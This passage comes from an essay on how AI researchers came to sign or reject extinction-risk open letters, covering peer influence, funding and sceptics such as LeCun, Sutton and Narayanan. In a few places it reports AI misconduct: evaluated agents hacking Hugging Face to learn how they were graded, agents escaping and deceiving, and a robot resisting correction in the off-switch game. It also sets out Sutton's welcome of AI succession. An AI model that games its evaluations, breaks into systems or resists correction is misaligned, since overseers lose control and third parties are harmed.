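These numbers are small, and they aren't adjusted for how many professors each place employs. The Center must also have added some names or job titles to the list after May 2023, because it describes two people as co-founders of xAI, a company that Elon Musk announced that July.

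Researchers do not seem to have followed their most eminent colleagues in deciding whether to sign. NYU, where LeCun is a professor, has twice as many names as Mila, where Bengio was scientific director, although Mila probably had more AI professors. Bengio was one of the best-known signatories in the world, but most of his Mila colleagues are missing from this part of the list, and three of them argued against the statement in Noema that summer.

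At Toronto, by contrast, the order of the names suggests that support spread among colleagues. In one run of eleven names, from Grosse to the emeritus professor Emanuel Adler, nine are from the University of Toronto, including an economist and a mathematician. A little further down, five of another eleven are from Duke University, which has no particular reputation for work on extinction risk. The Center did not sort the whole list by university, since other Toronto names are scattered through it. Most likely, somebody at each university asked colleagues to sign and their names arrived together. If so, the person who asked had more influence on them than the most famous person at the university.

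Many teachers signed along with their former students. Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever signed, as did Bengio's students Krueger and Ian Goodfellow, Russell's student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and Hendrycks, who had studied under both Song and Steinhardt. Barto signed, and so did Scott Niekum and Philip Thomas, whose doctorates he had supervised. Some ties crossed universities, since Ren of NYU had trained at Toronto and Maharaj of Toronto had trained at Mila.

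These pairs are weak evidence that teachers influenced their students. A few professors trained much of the field, so almost any long list of deep learning researchers would include some of their students. LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton but did not sign. Influence can also run from student to teacher, and Krueger had been trying to persuade Bengio for years.

### Influence or a shared surprise?

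Teachers and students tend to work on similar problems, which can make them more likely to sign the same letter even if neither influences the other. Suppose half of all research groups work closely with language models. After GPT-4 appears, 30% of the people in those groups become worried enough to sign, compared with 5% of everyone else, and each person decides alone. Overall, 17.5% of students sign. But a professor who signs probably works on language models, and so do that professor's students. Students of professors who sign will therefore sign about 26% of the time, compared with about 16% for other students.

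Sinan Aral of MIT, who signed the extinction statement, has measured how misleading such patterns can be. In 2009 he and two colleagues studied how a mobile app spread among 27 million users of an instant-messaging service. Friends often adopted it at around the same time, which looked like contagion, but more than half of the apparent contagion occurred because friends were already similar.

Open letters make it harder to tell who influenced whom. An organiser collects names in private and publishes them on one day, which hides the order in which people signed, one of the best clues to influence.

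The organisers' records would show who asked whom, when each person answered, whose names that person had already seen, and who refused. Without a record of the refusals, nobody can tell whether Toronto's researchers were more willing to sign than Mila's or received more invitations.

Another test would compare researchers who knew nobody in the safety community with those who had many friends there. If both groups became worried equally often after using GPT-4, surprise at the model would explain most of the change in their views. Yao and the other senior Chinese scientists are not isolated enough for this test, because most had worked or taught abroad.

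The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that no organiser seems to have tried. An organiser could send a draft letter to 400 researchers and tell a random half of them which close colleagues had already signed. If 30% of that half signed and only 20% of the others did, the difference would be the effect of knowing. The organiser could later survey both halves anonymously about how likely they thought extinction was, to find out whether the colleagues' names had changed people's beliefs or only their willingness to sign.

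Another approach is to look for a time when a respected colleague spoke out but no surprising new model had appeared. September 2026 is an imperfect example, because an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September and warned of human extinction, and prominent researchers quickly backed the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The resignation may have prompted Christiano to speak, or he and the researcher may both have been reacting to the same events.

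### What a signature costs

Signing an open letter takes little time and commits the signatory to nothing. One signatory of the pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec that they had not read all of it. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement and went on building more powerful systems. A professor could also sign and continue working to make models more capable.

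Some signatories had previously kept quiet about these risks in their professional lives. Krueger has said that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his career, and the Center acknowledged in its introduction to the statement that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The Center also wanted to create common knowledge, so that people would know that others were worried and that everyone else knew it too.

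Common knowledge matters because people may wait for others to speak first. Suppose 100 researchers are worried, but each will speak only after ten others have. All of them stay silent, and an observer concludes that nobody is worried. Then an organiser persuades ten of them to sign in confidence and publishes the names together. The other 90 are now willing to speak, and the number of publicly worried researchers rises from zero to 100, although nobody has changed their mind. Peer influence explains the whole rise in this example, but a historian could not use the signatures to date when the researchers became worried.

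Signing took more courage for some people than for others. Russell had been saying much the same in public since 2014, so he risked very little by signing again. Half of Toronto's ten signatories were assistant professors, who usually do not have tenure yet and have more to lose if senior colleagues think them foolish. But Hinton's name was at the head of the list, which probably made Toronto one of the safest places in the world to sign.

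A signature is also better evidence of a belief when people without that belief would refuse to sign. Signing the pause letter is therefore weak evidence that someone feared extinction, since people who did not fear it signed readily. Signing the May statement is stronger evidence, because its only sentence mentions extinction and few signers seem to have had second thoughts as Schneier did. Even so, someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it in good faith.

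### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 FLI's Statement on Superintelligence went much further than a six-month pause, calling for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that such AI could be developed safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, and FLI also lists Andrew Yao as a signatory.

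Russell described the demand more mildly than the text does. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement does not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reports that Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, and others criticised the statement for not explaining how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that agreement on a goal can motivate people to work out the details.

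Professors were less central to this letter than to the earlier ones. FLI also recruited Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and evangelical leaders, and published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, did not sign this letter. FLI was now trying to show politicians that voters wanted to stop the laboratories, whereas in March 2023 it had addressed the laboratories themselves in the hope that they would stop. The letter had more than 134,000 signatures by late 2026.

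### A letter against one company

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Its signatories accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

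Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that the Center "joined" the coalition, but the contact addresses on the statement's website are the Center's. Three and a half years earlier, Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, had signed the Center's one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

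The signatures on the new statement are good evidence of distrust of Anthropic but poor evidence about the risk of extinction, because a person can sign it without fearing loss of control. The statement attributes that warning to Anthropic and accuses the company of not acting on it. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed. So did Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for her work on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the people who worry most about extinction. Constantin quotes Hendrycks as saying, in a separate statement, that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

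The academic signatories were different too. The launch list included about a dozen mathematicians, three of them Fields medallists, but few deep learning professors. Krueger and the mathematician Adam Oberman signed from Mila, and Marcus from NYU. The six from Berkeley were three philosophers, a law professor, a statistician and the executive director of the centre Russell founded. Nobody from Toronto or Stanford was on the list.

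Hinton, Bengio and Russell were missing too. Hinton had said that month he was glad Anthropic warned people about the dangers. Bengio had criticised all the leading companies in October and may not have wanted to single one out. Toronto's absence may also be due to its ties to Anthropic, since Grosse had been dividing his time between the university and the company, and Duvenaud used to work there. Ties between colleagues, which probably led some people to sign the 2023 statement, may have discouraged some from signing this one.

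## Researchers and institutes that were not persuaded

Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton, Andrew Ng and other well-known sceptics had access to the same models as Bengio and Hinton, but did not come to fear losing control of AI. Surprise at the models was therefore not enough to change a researcher's mind. Better models could only unsettle researchers whose confidence depended on what models couldn't do. Some sceptics were confident for other reasons. They thought that new technology spreads slowly, that companies profit from fear or, in Sutton's case, that it would be fine for AI to take over.

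### LeCun and world models

LeCun, a professor at New York University, has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they lack world models. A world model, as he uses the term, predicts how the world will change if a system takes a particular action. For example, someone about to push a table knows that the cup on it will move too. LeCun thinks a system needs such predictions to plan, because planning means comparing the likely results of several actions. He also thinks a system cannot learn to make these predictions by predicting words, because text contains too little about the physical world.

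In January 2022 he turned this into a prediction. He said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.

LeCun presented a more general argument at NYU in March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose each token has a probability e of sending the answer irretrievably wrong. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

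(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign of the model.

The formula works only if the model can never repair a mistake. Reasoning models often go back and correct errors, so most of their mistakes don't ruin the final answer. By 2026, AI systems were writing long mathematical proofs that passed line-by-line computer checks. Under the formula, such proofs would be almost impossible unless e was tiny.

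LeCun has since acknowledged some of this progress. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are large exceptions, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. He added that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots still struggled with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training (金融界, 2026, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*). This gap is good evidence that language models lack something, but weaker evidence that they are harmless, since an agent can break into a company's computers without being able to do household chores.

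According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun still calls language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. The company gives him a financial interest in being right, but he held that view long before he founded it.

### Can engineers build in safe objectives?

LeCun's case for safety does not depend on language models being weak. In a design he published in 2022, a system uses its world model to predict the results of several plans, scores each plan against an objective and picks the one with the lowest score. Engineers can add further objectives as guardrails. For example, a household robot might be able to fetch coffee in 20 seconds by a route that would knock over a child, or in 30 seconds by another route. If its score counts only seconds, it takes the faster route and knocks over the child. A guardrail that adds 1,000 to the score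 of any plan that would hurt someone changes the scores to 1,020 and 30, so the robot takes the slower route.

LeCun thinks a planner with guardrails would be safer than a chatbot trained to avoid bad answers. In his view, training makes bad answers less likely, whereas the planner could not choose a plan that it predicted would break a guardrail. He also thinks the urge to dominate others comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine would not have it unless someone built it in. In the 2019 Facebook debate, he told Russell that people would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He said that if the machine misbehaved in an unforeseen way, they could add another safeguard.

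A guardrail covers only the harms that engineers thought to include and that the world model can predict. Engineers can add another later only if the machine lets them change its objectives. The off-switch game showed that a robot with a fixed objective can have a reason to resist correction even if it has no urge to dominate. Nobody has yet built a powerful system of LeCun's kind, so neither side can settle the disagreement by testing one.

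The incidents of summer 2026 did not change LeCun's mind either. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He blamed OpenAI's sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called leaky and horribly designed. He is probably right that better engineering would have prevented that breach. But OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack another company. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that they hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. If the agents were following instructions, as LeCun says, then the attack is a good example of the danger Russell describes.

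LeCun also said in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards would be safer than building jets, 박 reports. Jets are safe largely because regulators certify designs, investigate crashes and ground aircraft, so his comparison is a better argument against panic than against regulation.

### A colleague who trusted the measurements

Samuel Bowman, who also taught at NYU, was worried by 2021. His field was natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), he complained that its researchers had become so wary of hype that they made AI sound weaker than it was.

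One cause was that research on the weaknesses of language models lagged behind the newest models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing these weaknesses from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analysed with almost the same code, scored 96%. Anyone who read these papers alongside the latest results would have compared the failures of old models with the successes of new ones.

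Some tests also misled readers because researchers had people write questions until a particular model got one wrong, and kept only the questions it failed. That model then scores close to zero, however good it is. Researchers can use such a test to find a model's weaknesses, but they can learn almost nothing from the score about its overall ability.

In 2020 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller made the well-known argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman agreed, provided that "meaning" refers to the relation between words and things outside language. But a program could translate perfectly without access to meaning in that sense, so the argument does not predict what language models will fail to do, although other researchers cited it as though it did.

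Bowman thought underclaiming would hurt people who wanted to stop present harms. A company that sees a system working well will not trust a critic who says the system understands nothing, and may ignore the same critic's accurate warning that it is biased. He also thought underclaiming would leave society unprepared for more capable systems. He set out the arguments for catastrophic risk and judged that none was conclusive, though all had survived straightforward attempts to refute them. He quoted Ng's line about overpopulation on Mars as an example of the complacency he wanted to avoid.

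Bowman later joined Anthropic, and he signed the extinction statement in 2023. He and LeCun worked at the same university but judged models differently. Bowman had repeatedly measured how fast models were improving. He had helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, two widely used sets of language tests, and models overtook the human scores on each within two years of its release. LeCun cared more about how a model worked, so a new model built on the same principle gave him little reason to reconsider. Bowman also talked with different people, and his essay thanks Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, among many others, for conversations that shaped it.

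### Sutton's welcome for a successor

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is a professor at the University of Alberta. Amii, the institute in Edmonton, introduces him as its chief scientific adviser in *TURING AWARD WINNER Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke* (2025). He expects AI, or people whom AI has enhanced, to take over from ordinary humans. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument:

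1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Hinton could use nearly the same argument as Sutton to explain why he is frightened. Sutton's forecast is also similar to Bengio's. In Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton said that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). Bengio's range in 2023 was 5 to 20 years.

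In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, mainly because he thinks an intelligent agent must keep learning from its own experience. That summer he and Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab to build such agents. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that they hope to run one on 20 watts. If Sutton changed his mind about language models, he would expect succession sooner but have no new reason to fear it.

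He told Patel that people should be proud. In his view, the universe has passed from dust to stars, then planets, then life, and life is now producing designed beings. Humans can have children without understanding how intelligence works, he says, but the makers of AI will understand their creations and be able to improve them. He thinks people can choose whether to regard these beings as their offspring or as strangers. He also thinks that humanity's record is poor, and that insisting on keeping control because humans were here first would be a kind of entitlement.

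Patel accepted all four steps but did not find the conclusion reassuring. He pointed out that Nazis were human, yet people would still object to handing the future to a generation of them. Someone in Russia in the 1900s could likewise have wanted the tsar gone and still have asked what would replace him. Patel suggested treating AI the way parents treat children. Parents cannot plan their children's careers, but they can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether any values were universal, then agreed that teaching general principles was reasonable. He added that change should be voluntary.

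That condition brings him closer to his opponents than he seems to realise. Succession is voluntary only if people can refuse it, which they can do only while they still control AI. His first step also makes consent hard to obtain, since nobody can give it on humanity's behalf. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for people to decide their own fate. She describes an employee of a leading AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

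Better evidence about what models can do would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which outcomes would be good. Peer influence does not explain Sutton's view well, since his doctoral supervisor Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with him, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

### "Normal technology" at Princeton

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and at a similar pace. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they reject treating AI as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

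Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through society. Progress in a laboratory can be rapid while the later stages take decades. Electric motors did little for factories until owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Hospitals, courts and power companies adopt AI slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences, and they expect this slowness to give people time to notice problems. They would rely on ordinary defences, such as monitoring a system and limiting its access, rather than on making the model trustworthy.

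Kapoor and Narayanan's argument has held up better than LeCun's predictions because it concerns institutions more than models. Even if a model can prove theorems, hospitals must still allow it to treat patients. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without anyone first adopting them. Slow adoption gives little protection against a system that escapes the laboratory that built it, or AI that speeds up AI research inside one company. Kapoor and Narayanan now look for a middle ground between security experts and alignment researchers, and they wrote more than 13,000 words on the incidents.

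They have also said what would prove them wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That September he explained why he did not think this was close. AI was writing nearly all the code at software companies, he said, but they were shipping products only moderately faster. He argued that AI can take over any task people can specify, but people still do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He considers this bottleneck useful because it keeps people in control. People could lose that control if AI research became a closed loop without them, and he thinks regulators should concentrate on preventing this.

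Narayanan and Bengio therefore agree on one of the main dangers but disagree on how near it is. Some evidence comes from a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic made two years of progress with that help and would have made about 1.2 without it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical because METR admits substantial uncertainty and Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, redacted the most useful evidence. If METR's figure is roughly right, AI already helps AI research a great deal, but people are still involved.

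In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates the direction AI is heading in from the speed and scale of the change. Sceptics can reasonably doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and transform the world soon after. It is harder to deny that AI is doing more and more of the work of building AI, and Narayanan does not deny it.

### Ng, Li and the cost of regulation

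Andrew Ng of Stanford answered the extinction statement in June 2023 with a letter in his newsletter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* He wanted a conversation about realistic risks. Elsewhere he said that pandemics, climate change and asteroids were better examples of threats to humanity, and that AI would help people deal with them, so anyone who cared about survival should want AI to develop faster. That October he accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free, open models.

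Ng thinks governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's manufacturer cannot make it safe for every purpose. The analogy works for tools that do nothing until someone builds them into a product, but it fits agents less well, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, before there was a product to regulate.

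Of all these arguments, Ng's comparison of AI risk with overpopulation on Mars has held up worst. Researchers can now work productively on the problem because they have real cases of agents escaping, deceiving and coordinating. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" to decide whether anyone had built artificial general intelligence. He may well have meant it to deflate exaggerated claims, but there would be no need for such a test if the technology were centuries away.

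Fei-Fei Li created the ImageNet photo collection and co-founded Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. She wants policy to rest on "science, not science fiction". In 2024 she and Ng opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophe. Li argued that it would hurt universities and small companies, because developers required to be able to shut down their models would stop releasing them for others to use and modify. She also complained that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

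The bill's supporters answered that it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which no professor could afford. That does not fully answer Li, since academics depend on models that large companies give away. The governor vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of experts co-led by Li for advice. Their 2025 report did not endorse the fears of extreme risks, but it warned that doing nothing would be extremely harmful if those fears were right. It recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Li had not adopted Bengio's view, but she was now helping to recommend some of the same measures. People can support these measures without agreeing on the probability of extinction, and the measures would produce evidence about it.

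### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google in a dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", objects both to the forecast of catastrophe and to the way people talk about it. She, Bender and their two main co-authors answered the pause letter within days. They wrote that harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems, and that talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible. In their view, if a company's software wrongly denies someone a benefit, the company should answer for it. They named the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power as harms already happening.

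Bender and Alex Hanna argued later in 2023 that fear of extinction also serves the companies, because it advertises their products and encourages governments to ask the companies' executives how to control those products. Sinha (2026) makes a more recent version of this argument in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, and writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the AI policy debate in September 2026, and that this happens about once a year.

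*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes each premise of the objection that talk of extinction distracts people by raising hype and investment. The talk may not have raised either, since a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. Even if the talk did attract money, it would not follow that anyone paid less attention to bias. LeCun, who shares Gebru's and Bender's impatience with talk of extinction, told Forlini that it was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. It is not obvious that companies gain from frightening their customers, though they may gain from the rules that follow.

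Another question is how likely a disaster must be before it deserves attention. In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Like Bengio's FAQ, it denies that people must choose between present and future risks. Critics can answer that attention is limited, a claim about human behavior that researchers can test.

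*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that political scientists at the University of Zurich ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five, with short introductions, about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

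Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If the distraction hypothesis is right, headlines about extinction should lower the ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
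| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three or four of them would look significant by chance. Six of the seven effects go against the distraction hypothesis, though only one is clearly more than noise. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just misses the threshold after adjustment. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

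The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the third experiment, all the groups still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

So a few alarming headlines probably do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but the experiments cannot show what years of such headlines do. Participants could also give every harm a high rating, whereas a foundation that funds one project has less money for the next. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

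Campaigners have reason to doubt that warning about extinction gets people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained public action. Their study preceded the wave of alarm in September 2026, so their findings may no longer hold.

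A better test of the institutional claim would look at which laws pass and which cases regulators pursue. In California in 2024, for example, SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk, dominated the news, but the governor vetoed it and signed more than a dozen other AI bills, several of them on deepfakes and transparency.

Better models have weakened one part of the critics' case. The phrase "stochastic parrots" suggested to many readers that language models could only recombine text, which is not a useful way to describe a system that finds new proofs. But the critics' argument about responsibility did not depend on models being weak, and more capable systems give employers more ways to watch or replace staff. Gebru and Bender could therefore accept every result that alarmed Bengio and still want governments to deal first with what companies are doing now.

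## Who paid for safety research at universities, and when

Critics often say that fear of AI is good for AI companies. It has also brought some academics grants, fellowships and posts. A grant may change what a professor believes about the risk, allow a professor who is already worried to hire students and start work, or lead a professor to call the same research safety. Dates help to separate these effects, because a grant that arrives after a professor has become worried cannot have caused the worry.

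### The first 37 projects

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, most of it for technical work, according to CSER (2015). Russell's open letter had just come out, and Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that its long list of signatories moved Musk to give the money.

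That July FLI picked 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and planned to spend about $7 million on them over up to three years. Musk's gift covered $6 million. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, added $1,186,000. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The projects' subjects varied widely and included keeping superintelligent systems aligned, AI's effects on the economy, and human control of weapons.

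FLI capped university overheads at 15%, when American universities often charge more than 50%, and told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought these terms might partly explain why some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out and why the final list included rather little deep learning. If so, the first large grant programme in AI safety partly missed the researchers whose later change of mind attracted so much attention.

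A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. Many three-year projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. It judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and thought nine others were promising and would probably not have happened without the money. Another eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but continued research the applicants had already planned. These were rough judgements by a funder with a stake in the programme.

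Researchers also influenced government funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and he argued that one of its calls for proposals should include language similar to FLI's.

### Professors who were already interested

Open Philanthropy then approached leading machine learning professors. In July 2017 it announced $2.4 million over four years for safety research at Mila. Bengio and his co-investigators in Montreal got $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill got the rest. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), Bengio had said he could productively use $400,000 a year, which is the amount he was given. Open Philanthropy described Mila as already fairly well funded.

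Bengio was free to change his research plans, although some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reservations about them. Open Philanthropy's main condition was that it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising. It also hoped that his students, many of whom went on to other leading laboratories, would take an interest in safety.

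By then Bengio had already become more interested in AI safety. In a 2017 forum discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalls that Bengio was "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" at a conference three years earlier, and credits FLI's 2017 conference with changing his mind. Another says that David Krueger ran safety meetups at Mila and helped get Bengio interested. Forum comments are weak evidence by themselves, but these fit what Bengio said in an interview that year.

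The grant therefore cannot explain his first interest in safety, which came earlier, or his alarm, which came almost six years later. Donors may still have influenced him indirectly, because FLI needed money to organise the conference where he heard Russell speak. Paying for meetings may do more to change minds than paying for research, but it does not appear in a list of grants to professors.

Open Philanthropy also gave Percy Liang of Stanford $1,337,600 over four years from July 2017, enough to support about three graduate students. He planned to spend about a fifth of his research time on the agenda. Open Philanthropy lists his likely topics as making models resistant to hostile inputs, checking that programs do what they should, estimating how uncertain a model is, and giving machines goals in ordinary language. All of these would have interested machine learning researchers who had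 never thought about extinction. Liang believed the work would clarify how existing research on reliability related to the larger risks.

Liang is not among the first 260 or so names on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. He may have agreed with it without signing, but his case is a reason to doubt that accepting safety money commits a professor to publicly expressing alarm.

Jacob Steinhardt had been worried about catastrophic AI risk long before his grant, having discussed it with Russell and GiveWell in 2014, and he had advised Open Philanthropy on AI safety. In December 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years for his students at Berkeley, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Knowing his work well probably helped Open Philanthropy make a better-informed decision, but it also meant that its advisers and some of its grant recipients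 came from the same small group. In January 2021 Russell's centre received another $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

These awards and the 2016 grant that launched Russell's centre total about $22 million, half of what Google reportedly paid in 2013 for the company Hinton had started with two students.

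### AI2050

In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, launched AI2050 with $125 million over five years. They asked researchers to imagine that AI has turned out very well for society by 2050, and to work on the problems that had to be solved to get there. AI2050 was much larger than any earlier university grant for AI safety, but its fellowships could also go to work on medicine or the economy. Roger Grosse's 2024 fellowship in Toronto, for research on safety cases, is one of those that clearly concern advanced AI.

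Schmidt Sciences, the couple's foundation, also runs a programme called Science of Trustworthy AI, which is more directly about safety. One of its grants went to Krueger at Mila. Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger* describes his wider aim as reducing the risk of human extinction, but the project is about a flaw in tests of language models. A model may have trained on reworded versions of the test questions, and so score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This matters as much to someone who only wants to know which chatbot is better at algebra as to a company that relies on such tests to decide whether a model is dangerous, so we can infer little from the project's subject about why a researcher chose it.

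### Governments arrive in 2023

In February 2023 the NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million research programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Dan Hendrycks, who publicised the programme, wrote that it had taken a year of negotiation, so the planning began well before ChatGPT's release. The first awards, made that autumn, came to $10.9 million. The NSF says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI, so these awards were under 2% of one year's total.

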